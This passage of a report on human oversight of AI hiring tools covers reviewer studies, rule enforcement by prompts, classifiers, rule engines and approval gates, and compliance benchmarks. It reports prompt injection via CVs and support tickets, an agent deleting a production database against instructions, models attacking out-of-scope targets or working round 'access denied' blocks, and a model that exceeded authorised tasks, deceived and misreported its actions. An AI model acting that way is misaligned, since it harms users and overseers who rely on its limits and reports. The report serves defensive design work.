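Ben Green draws a harsher conclusion from such evidence. After analysing 41 policy documents from around the world, he argued in 2022 that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence does not support this assumption. He thinks such policies can also do harm, because they let a public agency adopt a flawed algorithm that it might otherwise have had to abandon. The agency can point to the official who reviews the output, which makes the algorithm look legitimate and lets the agency avoid responsibility when the algorithm causes harm. Green would instead hold the institution responsible, and would require evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do it.

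In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish described how blame for a system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who had little power to prevent it. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. A recruiter who approved a discriminatory rejection among 300 others could easily end up in this position.

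Being officially in charge does not make people feel in control. In a drone-oversight experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and saw a weaker link between their actions and a crash than participants who had one.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise the phrase "human in the loop", comparing its use to greenwashing, in which companies make a product sound better for the environment than it is. In robotics, the phrase meant specifically that a human controller received information from sensors and sent instructions back. A system that ranks applicants usually has no way to receive such instructions, and the human "in the loop" may only see the output. Wilson and colleagues advise asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. The paper is an essay with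 no new data, but these are sensible questions to ask any vendor.

These objections apply less to the AI Act than to many of the policies Green examined, because adding a reviewer neither changes a system's risk category nor replaces safer design. Green's demand for evidence is harder to answer, because Article 14 does not expressly require a provider to show that overseers catch errors. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, calls for such a requirement. It says oversight sometimes works, citing child welfare professionals who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. It also reports an experiment in which people failed to learn over several rounds to disregard a poor algorithm, even after an explanation of how it worked.

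### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to tell the successes from the failures. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and conclude that a person can reliably do this only if she meets four conditions:

- *Causal power.* She can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does nothing gives her none.
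- *Epistemic access.* She knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to know what would reduce it.
- *Self-control.* She can decide on an action and carry it out. A task so dull that nobody could stay attentive undermines this.
- *Fitting intentions.* She wants to reduce the risk.

According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for what happens. This also offers a reply to Elish's problem. If the recruiter could not have known that a rejection was discriminatory, she was not an effective overseer, and it is wrong to blame her for the result.

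Oversight failed for different reasons in the experiments. The doctors in Pakistan could reject the advice and presumably wanted the right diagnosis, but did not recognise which advice was wrong. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew that the software could discriminate, but some used their freedom to favour the kind of applicant they already preferred. Neither a better explanation of the software nor the abilities listed in Article 14(4), which mostly concern power and knowledge, would have changed that.

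### What helps reviewers

Training probably has to be specific. General instruction on AI did not protect the doctors in the 2025 trial. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote software. They missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks that could not reveal them, yet they felt confident. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend training overseers on cases where the system is known to be wrong. For the hiring tool, this could mean showing recruiters examples of good applicants it ranked low because of a career break. The idea is plausible, but a trial still needs to compare such training with the general kind.

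There is better evidence for warnings about particular cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors, all with AI training, assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, again with errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light rating each piece of advice, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. Vaccaro and colleagues found that displaying an AI system's confidence had no significant benefit on average. The traffic light may have worked better because it came from other models, which don't necessarily make the same mistakes as the first.

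Reviewers also benefit from evidence they can check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court filings in debt cases met legal requirements. An assistant that cited its sources cut their errors by 47% to 62% on three of the requirements, and they worked 24% to 34% faster. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Citations may have helped more because they lead reviewers to a document that can prove the AI wrong. A hiring tool could similarly link each reason for a low rank to the relevant line of the CV.

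Reviewers need time to carry out such checks, but time alone does not seem to be enough. The doctors in Pakistan had over 12 minutes per case, far more than most recruiters spend on a CV.

The evidence on authority is indirect. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A recruiter with formal permission to override the software may therefore still hold back if she thinks her employer likes its ranking. The professionals also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the study, recommends providing both and monitoring the combined decisions of people and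 software for bias.

Under selective review, people see only some of the cases. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the software uses it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks this was more accurate than letting people choose freely. The benefit depends on how well the software predicts its own errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems with almost equal accuracy. To reach a set level of reliability, one needed human review of 29.6% of cases and the other needed 39.2%.

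### An example with 1,000 rejections

Suppose the hiring tool drafts 1,000 rejection letters, of which 5%, or 50, are wrong. An approval gate holds every letter until the recruiter has read it. The number of wrong letters that still go out is

50 × (1 − *r* × *d*)

where *r* is the share of wrong rejections that reach her and *d* is the share of those that she detects. If she reads everything, *r* is 1. For *d*, take the 45.5% of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly against wrong advice. She then catches about 23 wrong rejections and lets 27 through. At the inexperienced radiologists' rate of 19.8%, she lets 40 through. CVs are not mammograms, so these figures show the size of the problem and do not predict a result.

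Now suppose that separate software flags suspicious rejections and the recruiter reads only those. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates checks on food benefits in the United States, assumes that software flags 80% of detectable errors, that 80% of its flags are real errors, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they see. At these rates, the software would raise 50 flags on the letters, 40 of them for real errors.

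| Arrangement | Letters read | Wrong rejections caught | Wrong rejections sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all, detects 19.8% | 1,000 | 10 | 40 |
| Reads all, detects 45.5% | 1,000 | 23 | 27 |
| Reads flagged letters only, detects 45.5% | 50 | 18 | 32 |
| Reads flagged letters only, detects 80% | 50 | 32 | 18 |
| Detects 80% of flagged errors and 45.5% of the others | 1,000 | 37 | 13 |

Selective review cuts her reading by 95%, but it catches more errors only if she uses the time saved to check the flagged letters more carefully. With the flags described here, her detection rate has to rise from 45.5% to above 57% for her to catch more errors than by reading everything. That seems achievable if she has 20 times as long for each letter and the flag shows what to check, but the 80% in the simulation is an assumption.

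The flags are also unusually accurate, because the software wrongly flags only 10 of the 950 correct rejections, or about 1%. If it wrongly flagged 10% of them, she would have to read 135 letters to see the same 40 errors. Letters that nobody reads may also count as solely automated decisions under the GDPR, so an employer could not adopt this arrangement just because it is accurate.

Errors that the flagging software cannot recognise are a greater danger. Suppose 20 of the 50 wrong rejections result from how the tool treats career breaks, and the flagging software treats career breaks the same way. It then flags only 24 real errors, the recruiter corrects 19, and 31 wrong letters go out. That is more than if she had read all 1,000 and caught errors at the radiologists' rate of 45.5%. In the benefits simulation, too, finding every detectable error did not reveal the other kinds. Combining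 flags with ordinary review worked better than flags alone. When the flags caught fewer errors, the combination allowed 25 jurisdictions instead of 17 to reach their accuracy target.

The employer's ordinary review could mean reading a random tenth of the unflagged letters, which would rescue only about one more applicant per 1,000 letters. But if the recruiter also compares how often the tool rejects qualified applicants with and without career breaks, she can discover the fault behind all 20 errors.

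## How do written rules control a model whose weights stay fixed?

Once a recruiter has found that the hiring tool marks down applicants with career breaks, her employer can write a rule that no one may be rejected for a career gap without human review. The rule can take any of the four forms of the policy layer, each of which acts at a different point between the CV and the rejection letter. Suppose Marta, an accountant who spent four years at home with her children, is one of 240 applicants for a post. The tool reads her CV, ranks her 212th and drafts a rejection letter.

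One part of the rule, whether a rejection is "on the ground of" a gap, takes interpretation. Software can check the other part, whether a person has reviewed the letter, by looking it up. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls the first kind of policy fuzzy and the second strict. She also distinguishes hard enforcement, which uses deterministic software that always gives the same answer to the same input, from soft enforcement, which relies on a model and carries no guarantee. She recommends hard enforcement wherever a policy is strict enough to allow it, so the employer would split the rule between several forms.

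### A rule in the system prompt

The vendor's software joins the system prompt, the job description and Marta's CV into one text and sends it to the model. In this form the rule might read:

> Do not lower an applicant's rank because of a career gap. If a gap would affect your assessment, say so and mark the application for human review.

The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Each calculation uses all the earlier text, so the two new sentences change the probabilities even though the weights stay the same. Suppose the model is listing its reasons and has written "The main weakness of this application is". The most likely continuation may be "a four-year gap" without the rule, but adding the rule may make "limited experience of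 tax audits" more likely.

One danger in that example is that the model could change the reason it writes and still rank Marta 212th. The rule may not affect the ranking at all. A numerical comparison of CV and job description, as in one version of Punzi and colleagues' design, usually takes no instructions as input, so a sentence in the system prompt would not change the result.

A system prompt rule works only if earlier training has taught the model to follow instructions. A model that has only learned to continue text might respond to the rule by writing another rule, as if completing a staff handbook. Even a well-trained model receives the rule and the CV as parts of the same text, so an applicant can hide an instruction such as "rank this candidate first" in a CV. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes the same weakness in a customer service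 agent that retrieves a support ticket, follows instructions planted in it and discloses account data.

Baracaldo calls control by prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement. She describes an AI agent that deleted a company's production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. She doesn't object to guiding a model with a prompt, only to treating that guidance as enforcement. Kaptein and colleagues likewise hold that a prompt only makes bad sequences of actions less likely. A prompt may still be the best place to start for the fuzzy half of the career-gap rule, because it is the only one of the four forms that can change how the model assesses Marta.

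### A second model that reads the policy

The vendor can have a second model check what the first has written. Companies have long used classifiers for this, but a traditional classifier is not given the policy itself. It learns from thousands of examples that people have labeled as acceptable or not. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that any change to the policy therefore requires retraining the classifier.

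gpt-oss-safeguard avoids this by taking the policy as an input. OpenAI released it in two sizes, with weights that anyone can download. For each check it receives a written policy and the text to judge, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. In Marta's case, the text would be the ranking model's reasons and the draft letter.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends dividing a policy into instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. A short version of the career-gap rule could look like this:

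```
INSTRUCTIONS  Decide whether the text rejects the applicant because of
              a career gap. Return 1, 0 or "review", and the rule number.
DEFINITIONS   A career gap is six months or more without paid work.
VIOLATES (1)  G1: The text gives a gap, or its length, as a reason.
              G2: The text gives a reason that only restates the gap.
SAFE (0)      The text mentions a gap but rejects for other reasons.
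UNCLEAR       Return "review".
EXAMPLES      "Out of the profession since 2021."           1, G2
              "No experience of tax audits."                0
```

The guide advises authors to avoid words such as "generally" and to include a way to send ambiguous cases to manual review. Early tests suggest that policies of 400 to 600 tokens, about a page, work best, although the model can handle about 10,000. Adding more policies to the same check slightly reduces accuracy. An employer that pasted in its whole recruitment handbook would therefore probably get worse results than one that wrote a page on career gaps.

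The policy goes into the classifier's system prompt, so the classifier also depends on its training to apply the policy. gpt-oss-safeguard is modelled on Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained that tool by rewarding it when its judgements under a policy matched those of human experts.

IBM's Granite Guardian models work in a similar way but are more rigid. The user writes a criterion in ordinary language, and the model answers "yes" if the text meets it and "no" if it doesn't. IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* reports that, on one test of user-written requirements, the underlying language model scored 0.569 with a prompt alone and 0.844 after IBM trained it as a judge. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

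The yes-or-no design makes small edits risky. With the criterion "the text rejects the applicant because of a career gap", a "yes" means the letter has a problem. If an editor changes this to "the text does not reject the applicant because of a career gap", a "yes" means the letter is acceptable, but the vendor's software may still hold letters on a "yes" and release them on a "no". An employer in Warsaw also could not assume that its rule would work on letters in Polish, because IBM has trained and tested these models only on English and says that custom criteria need testing.

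Both classifiers can explain their verdicts, which helps a recruiter who wants to know why a letter was stopped. But IBM Research warns that its model's written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached the verdict. More seriously, a classifier judges only the text it receives. If Marta's letter says that other candidates matched the post more closely, the correct verdict under the policy is 0, even if the gap put her in 212th place.

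Ordinary software has to act on a classifier's result, because the classifier doesn't stop anything by itself. OpenAI lets developers decide what to do with the result.

### A rule engine that holds the letter

A rule engine runs just before an action. For the career-gap rule, it could apply these conditions in order and stop at the first that fits:

```
when the software is about to send a letter:
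    if the letter is not a rejection              -> allow
    if a recruiter has refused this letter        -> block
    if a recruiter has approved this letter       -> allow
    if gap_months is missing or at least 6        -> ask a person
    if the classifier's verdict is not 0          -> ask a person
    otherwise                                     -> allow
```

Marta's gap is 48 months, so the engine holds her letter under the fourth condition. The engine can't detect why the model ranked her low, so it uses the length of the gap instead. This makes the rule broader than the original sentence, because it also holds letters to people with gaps who plainly lack a required qualification. The extra letters take up the recruiter's time, but the rule no longer depends on the model's output revealing the reason for the ranking.

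The rule still depends on the data, and the ranking model itself may have extracted `gap_months` from the CV. If the model misclassified Marta's unpaid work for a school association as a job, it might record a gap of zero, and only the classifier could still catch the letter.

Kaptein and colleagues offer a formal account of such an engine. They write each policy as a function:

*π*(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, *Σ*) → [0, 1]

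| Input | What it contains | For Marta's letter |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | The agent's identity and registered details | The hiring tool, its purpose and its risk class |
| *P* | The path, meaning every step so far with its input and output | The tool read the CV, recorded a gap of 48 months, ranked her 212th and drafted a letter |
| *s*\* | The action the agent proposes to take next | Send the rejection letter |
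| *Σ* | Facts shared across all the organisation's agents | How many applicants with gaps the tool has rejected this week |

The function returns the probability that the proposed action would break the policy. For the career-gap rule, it returns 1 if the action is to send a rejection and the path shows a gap but contains no approval, and 0 otherwise.

Ordinary access control is a special case in which the rule depends only on the agent and the type of action, so it could only block all of the tool's letters or allow them all. The career-gap rule also needs the path, because the same action is acceptable only after a review. A rule could also use the shared state, for example to pause the tool once it has rejected an unusual share of applicants with gaps, which can't be seen from any single applicant's path.

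An engine usually applies several policies at once. It combines their answers into one score:

*v* = 1 − (1 − *π*₁)(1 − *π*₂) … (1 − *π*ₙ)

If any policy returns 1, the score is 1. If two policies return 0.2 and 0.3, it is 0.44. Kaptein and colleagues interpret the score, *v*, as the probability that the action breaks at least one policy, which is strictly correct only if the violations are independent of one another. They also acknowledge that many low values can combine into a high score. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 give a score of 0.64, so the engine may stop an action even though no single policy returned a high value.

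The engine then uses the score to pass the action, block it and end the task, or "steer" it. Steering means pausing the task while the engine gives the agent a hint, alerts someone or asks a person for approval. If the recruiter approves Marta's letter, the approval becomes a new step in the path. The policy then returns 0, and the letter can go out.

There seems to be a gap in this scheme. A letter that needs approval scores 1, and so does a letter that nobody may ever send, so the score alone can't tell the engine whether to ask or to block. *Policy Cards*, a proposed format for machine-readable rules, avoids the difficulty because every rule names its own effect. Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, writes each rule in JSON, a common text format for structured data, as a combination of who acts, what they do, to what, under which condition and with which result. The result must be `allow`,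 `deny` or `require_escalation`. The main fields of the career-gap rule would be:

```
id:         AR-HIRE-GAP-REVIEW
subject:    agent
action:     send_letter
resource:   rejection
condition:  gap_months >= 6 AND approved == false
effect:     require_escalation
```

Rules with clear fields can still miss cases or conflict. In one example, Mavračić gives three rules for a bank's payments agent. They allow low-risk payments of up to 2,000 to known payees, escalate payments of 1,000 or more to new payees, and deny payments that fail identity or sanctions checks. None of them covers a payment of 500 to a new payee that raises no other concern. The escalation rule also applies to unexpected locations, so a small payment to a known payee from such a location matches both that rule and the one that allows payments. An engine therefore needs a default for cases that no rule covers and an order of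 precedence for cases that several rules cover. For rejection letters, the safest choice is to ask a person in both situations.

Whether an engine binds the model depends on how the vendor connects it. Kaptein and colleagues call compliance voluntary if the agent chooses whether to consult the engine, and enforced if no action can take place without passing through it. The vendor could enforce compliance by giving only the engine the password to the mail server. The tool also shouldn't be able to write and run its own code, which could give it another way to send mail. If the engine breaks down, it should hold all letters rather than release them unchecked.

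An employer that buys the tool as an online service may be unable to put its own engine in front of the mail server. If the vendor shares only logs, the employer's software can report a wrongful rejection after the letter is sent but can't prevent it.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* is a conceptual paper without experiments, and two of its authors work for Kyvvu, a company that is developing an engine of this kind. The scores in Kyvvu's product currently indicate how serious a concern is, because the company does not yet have the data to turn them into true probabilities. This matters little for the career-gap rule, which always returns 0 or 1. But if a rule held letters when the "risk of discrimination" exceeded 0.3, that threshold would not correspond to any known probability of discrimination.

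### An approval gate

When the engine's result is to ask a person, the approval gate saves the task in its current state, places Marta's letter in a queue and shows the recruiter the case. The recruiter can approve the letter, refuse it or move Marta up the ranking.

Kaptein and colleagues argue that human approval is only one component of control. The policy must also specify when to ask for approval, what to show the reviewer and what her approval permits. Their sample policy requires an approval somewhere in the path before a high-risk agent takes any external action. If the hiring tool handled all 240 applicants in one task, the recruiter's approval of the first letter would therefore release the other 239. To prevent this, each approval has to name the applicant and the version of the letter, so that a letter the model rewrites after approval returns to the queue.

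The recruiter's screen also affects whether she can apply the fuzzy part of the rule. If it shows only the letter and an "approve" button, she has no information about the gap. The gate should show her that the engine stopped the letter because of a 48-month gap, along with the classifier's verdict, the relevant lines of the CV and the requirements in the advertisement. Showing the rank Marta receives when the model reads her CV without the dates would also help.

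The gate also needs a rule for requests that no reviewer answers. They have to stay in the queue for "no rejection without human review" to hold.

### The life of a rule

A rule starts as a sentence on which several people have to agree. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026), in *Granite.Trust Policy Tools*, present a format from IBM that lawyers and engineers can both edit. It uses YAML, a plain-text format that relies on labels and indentation. An abridged entry for the career-gap rule might be:

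```
risk: rejection_for_career_gap
short_reply_type: ESCALATE_TO_HUMAN
exception: CAREER_GAP_EXCEPTION
policy:
  reply_cannot_contain:
    - A career gap, or its length, as a reason for rejection
  reply_may_contain:
    - A requirement in the advertisement that the applicant does not meet
```

Unlike a Policy Card, which describes an agent's permitted actions, the format describes what a model may write. An IBM tool converts such entries into criteria for Granite Guardian, and engineers can also use the entries to generate training data. However, the vendor would still need a rule engine to act on Granite Guardian's result and hold a letter.

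Baracaldo and colleagues tried the format with two small groups. In the first trial, five legal, security and AI specialists discussed 102 prepared policies, and a sixth person, who had real authority in the organisation, decided which to accept. Discussion reduced the set to 80, mainly because many policies overlapped. In the second trial, three legal experts wrote a new policy. They found the format easy to understand but copied it into Word to edit it and track changes.

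Participants in both trials largely ignored the administrative fields, which include the version, the exception and the type of reply. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest that developers can fill these in later. That seems unwise for the career-gap rule, because its reply type, `ESCALATE_TO_HUMAN`, is what requires human review. If a developer chose `SILENT_LOG` instead, the model would respond normally and the case would only be recorded, which would defeat the rule's purpose.

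Whoever writes a rule also has to check whether it conflicts with other rules. Suppose another rule requires the model to prefer accountants with five years of uninterrupted recent experience. That rule would count the break in Marta's career against her, which the first rule forbids. IBM's tool looks for such conflicts by comparing topics and checking whether one policy permits what another forbids, but people still have to decide which rule prevails. Here the employer would have to ask whether the job needs uninterrupted experience.

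The next step is to test the draft policy on past cases. OpenAI's guide suggests running it through the classifier to see how it would label existing content, and Mavračić proposes replaying logged events. Suppose the employer has records of 2,000 rejections, 300 of which went to people with gaps of at least six months. The engine would have held all 300. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 25 hours, and the employer can decide whether to accept that or raise the threshold to a year.

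A system prompt rule needs a different test, one that checks whether the rule changes the model's assessments. The vendor can make pairs of CVs that differ only in a career gap and compare their ranks with and without the rule. It should repeat each run because the same model can give different answers to the same input. Past recruiter decisions are a poor standard for judging the results because they may contain the same bias.

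The next step is a trial on live applications. Kaptein and colleagues recommend starting in a flag-only mode, in which the engine logs its answers but doesn't act on them. This works for an engine or a classifier but not for a prompt, because the model either receives the text or doesn't. The vendor can instead run a second copy of the tool with the new prompt on the same applications and hide its rankings from the recruiters. OpenAI's guide also mentions testing alternative definitions against each other in production. In hiring, that would mean treating applicants for the same post under different rules, which an employer would find hard to justify. Flagging also has a drawback, because letters that the new rule would have stopped still go out during the trial.

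Someone then has to activate the rule. Under Mavračić's scheme, software first checks that the card is complete and consistent, and every change creates a new version that needs approval. Kaptein and colleagues note that a policy change takes effect for all agents at once. This is convenient for the engine and the gate, because the new rule applies to the next letter. But a ranking compares applicants with one another. If the employer changes the system prompt when the tool has read 120 of the 240 CVs, half of the applicants will have scores based on the old instructions and half on the new. The employer should rank everyone again or save the change for the next vacancy.

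From then on, the logs must record which version applied to each decision. An engine is deterministic, so an auditor who has the rule, the path and the shared state can reproduce its answer exactly. A language model may not give the same answer twice, so the log must also include the model's version, the full prompt and the actual output. Such a log contains a lot of personal data. Kaptein and colleagues suggest that the organisation could store the record of rules and decisions separately from the CVs and letters, which fewer people should be able to open. The card for the payments agent specifies that logs are kept for 90 days, which would fall short of the six months that Article 26 requires of the employer.

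If the new rule causes trouble, the employer can roll it back. Policy Cards have a change management section that can include a "backout plan" for undoing a change. Restoring the old text takes minutes, but it won't recall letters that have already gone out, so someone has to use the logs to find the applicants affected. The restored text may also produce different results if the vendor has since moved to a newer model. A full rollback then requires the old model too.

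### The four forms side by side

The table assumes that the employer uses the vendor's tool and that the vendor has opened some settings to its customers.

| Form | Who can read it | Who can edit it | How fast an edit takes effect | Whether the model can disregard it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt rule | Anyone with access to the prompt, since it is ordinary language | The vendor; the employer, if the vendor allows it | With the next CV, though a fair ranking may require a fresh start | Yes |
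| Policy-reading classifier | Anyone with access to the policy, since it is ordinary language | The vendor; the employer, if the vendor allows it | With the next text it checks | The ranking model can't switch it off, but the classifier may misapply its own policy |
| Rule engine | People who can follow formal conditions | The vendor's developers; the employer, for thresholds and other open settings | With the next action | No, if every letter must pass through the engine, but the model may supply it with wrong data |
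| Approval gate | The recruiters who use it and anyone with access to its settings | The vendor or the employer, depending on the product | With the next letter | No, if every letter must pass through the gate, but the recruiter may approve a wrong one |

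## How reliably do AI systems obey rules given to them at run time?

A language model can fail to follow a rule in its system prompt, and how often it fails depends on the model, the kind of rule and the user's request. A rule engine applies its conditions exactly, but someone must first translate the policy into those conditions, and the translation can lose part of the policy's meaning.

### When a user's request conflicts with a rule

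Suppose the system prompt forbids the hiring tool to lower anyone's rank for a career gap, and a recruiter types "put people with unbroken careers first". The model should follow the system prompt. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations five times each on 499 conflicts of this type. All three researchers work for HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security products. On average, the models followed the system prompt's rule 84.6% of the time. GPT 5.4 followed it 98.3% of the time, and Qwen 3 235B, a model with openly available weights, 60.4%. In control cases where the request didn't conflict with the rule, the average was 96.6%.

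The averages also differ widely by type of rule. In the table, a tool is a function the model can call, such as one that sends an email.

| Rule in the system prompt | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Discuss only the permitted topic | 97.1% |
| Use only the permitted settings or targets when calling a tool | 91.5% |
| Do not use one particular tool | 89.5% |
| Use no tools except those listed | 70.4% |
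| Keep certain details from a record in the answer | 68.7% |
| Do not use any tool | 53.2% |

Models did worst on the blanket ban on tools, which ordinary software can enforce perfectly by not giving the model any tools.

When the system prompt also told models to ignore attempts to override a rule, their average compliance with the rule rose from 78.3% to 93.2% on a set of direct requests to break it. When the prompt also prescribed how to refuse, the average fell to 85.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6% to 41.1%. McCauley and colleagues caution that the lower scores may not mean models broke the original rule more often, because a model that kept the rule but refused in its own words also failed this version of the test.

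The drop shows that the model can miss each instruction added. If a model follows each of 20 rules 98% of the time, and its failures are independent, it follows all 20 in only about 67% of cases. Real failures probably cluster in the same difficult cases, which would raise that share. The benchmark doesn't vary the number of rules, so it can't show how compliance changes as an employer's rulebook grows.

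Two studies from early 2025, *IHEval* and *Control Illusion*, had already examined conflicts between instructions. *IHEval* covered system messages, user messages, earlier conversation and tool output, but McCauley and colleagues point out that it supplied the tool calls in advance. In some of their own tests, the model chose its actions and had to continue from the results, as a working agent does. *Control Illusion* examined whether models favour certain kinds of constraint regardless of who issues them. Later in 2025, *SpecEval* audited 16 models against the behaviour their developers had publicly promised. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest average compliance, at 84%, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79%.

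The strongest models have since come close to the maximum on some tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 99.99% on the company's tests in which users try to override higher-priority instructions. This figure should be read with some caution, because OpenAI uses the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train and test the model. It also covers only one expensive model, so it would not apply to an employer whose hiring vendor builds on a cheaper one.

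Hostile input can override rules given as text. In *IH-Benchmark*, average compliance with those rules was only 69.6% when a conflicting instruction came from material the model was processing.

### Rules about how the model should judge

The hiring tool could mark Marta down for her career gap without a recruiter asking it to, because the model may have learned to do so in training. A benchmark of conflicting instructions doesn't test whether the rule on career gaps can override that tendency.

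*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examines whether a GPT-4o agent that helped people reflect on their experiences followed its system prompt. Some rules, such as those on length, could be checked by counting. The agent averaged 3.8 sentences per turn under a vague instruction to avoid long responses, and 2.3 under an explicit limit of two, which was shorter but still over the limit. Other rules concerned the agent's manner. The prompt told it not to be overly agreeable, yet it validated what the user had said in 51.7% of turns and hardly ever challenged anyone.

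GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may follow both kinds of rule more closely. The difference between the two kinds seems more likely to last. People may disagree about how much agreement is too much, so a rule against agreeing too much is harder for a model to follow and for a person to check than a rule about the number of sentences, which anyone can count.

The career-gap rule requires the model to mark an application for human review, which is easy to check, and to weigh evidence in a certain way, which is harder to check. The vendor could make the weighing easier to check by requiring the model to list each requirement in the advertisement and cite the line of the CV that meets it. A recruiter could then see that Marta meets all six requirements and still ranks 212th. The list would make unfair rankings easier to spot, but wouldn't always prevent them.

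### Company policies in longer tasks

Companies that use AI agents for customer service have a similar problem, because an agent that changes bookings or issues refunds has to follow a long policy through many steps. *Beyond IVR* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for such agents, compares them with automated phone menus. A menu ensures compliance by forcing every caller down a fixed path, which callers find annoying. A language model can handle unexpected requests, but nothing in the conversation itself forces it to verify the caller's identity first.

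*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can break policy. It can take a forbidden action, such as granting a change to a customer who isn't eligible, or it can skip a required step. The hiring tool would be taking a forbidden action if it sent a letter nobody had approved, and skipping a required step if it failed to mark Marta's application for review. Skipped steps are harder to find because the log contains no wrong action. Kang and colleagues turn the policy into a map of the workflow, which a second program uses to track where the agent is and tell it which step comes next.

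*PolicyGuard* (2026) instead has a second model read the policy and the whole conversation before any action that changes something, such as an order or a payment. If a required condition has not been met, the second model blocks the action and tells the agent what to do first. Both papers argue that rules in the prompt need outside support, but each proposes its own method of providing it, so evidence from other sources is useful.

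OpenAI tested its models in simulated offices with messaging, email and sales software, on tasks made deliberately tricky by ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. It ran them with and without a written confirmation policy that specified when the model had to stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. This policy is an approval gate written as a system prompt rule.

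| Model | Any unwanted outcome, without policy | Any unwanted outcome, with policy | Unauthorised transactions, without policy | Unauthorised transactions, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy cut unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths for GPT-5.6 Sol, without any retraining. It made less difference to GPT-6 Astra, which made fewer unauthorised transactions even without the policy. OpenAI had also trained Astra to follow such policies, so the results don't show how well a written policy works on a model without that training. The tasks were unusually hard, so the rates in ordinary offices should be lower. But an agent with written instructions to ask first still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of these tests, and an approval gate enforced by software would have stopped them.

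Precise wording also matters when instructions set the limits of a task. In tests included in the system card, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). After the institute ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%). However, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced its behaviour.

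Astra was less reliable when it had to infer a limit. In another OpenAI test, models ran into an obstacle such as an "access denied" message. Astra looked for a way round it in 19% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 64%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally surround the models.

### The model that OpenAI held back

A newer model may follow the same rules less reliably than the one it replaces. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking back with them. It also behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately.

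Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of giving up early, but sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it is difficult to balance persistence and safety, because the persistence that gets a model past an ordinary obstacle can also take it past a limit. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says OpenAI worked on stronger safeguards before releasing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

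OpenAI caught this problem before release, and it hasn't published enough detail to show how often GPT-6.1 Astra broke an explicit written rule. But the case is a good reason for the hiring vendor to repeat its tests whenever it changes models. With a new model, the employer's rule on career gaps could protect a smaller share of applicants even though its wording hasn't changed. Because of the misreporting, the surrounding software should write the tool's log, since the model's own account of its actions may include a review that never took place.

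### Classifiers and policies they have not seen before

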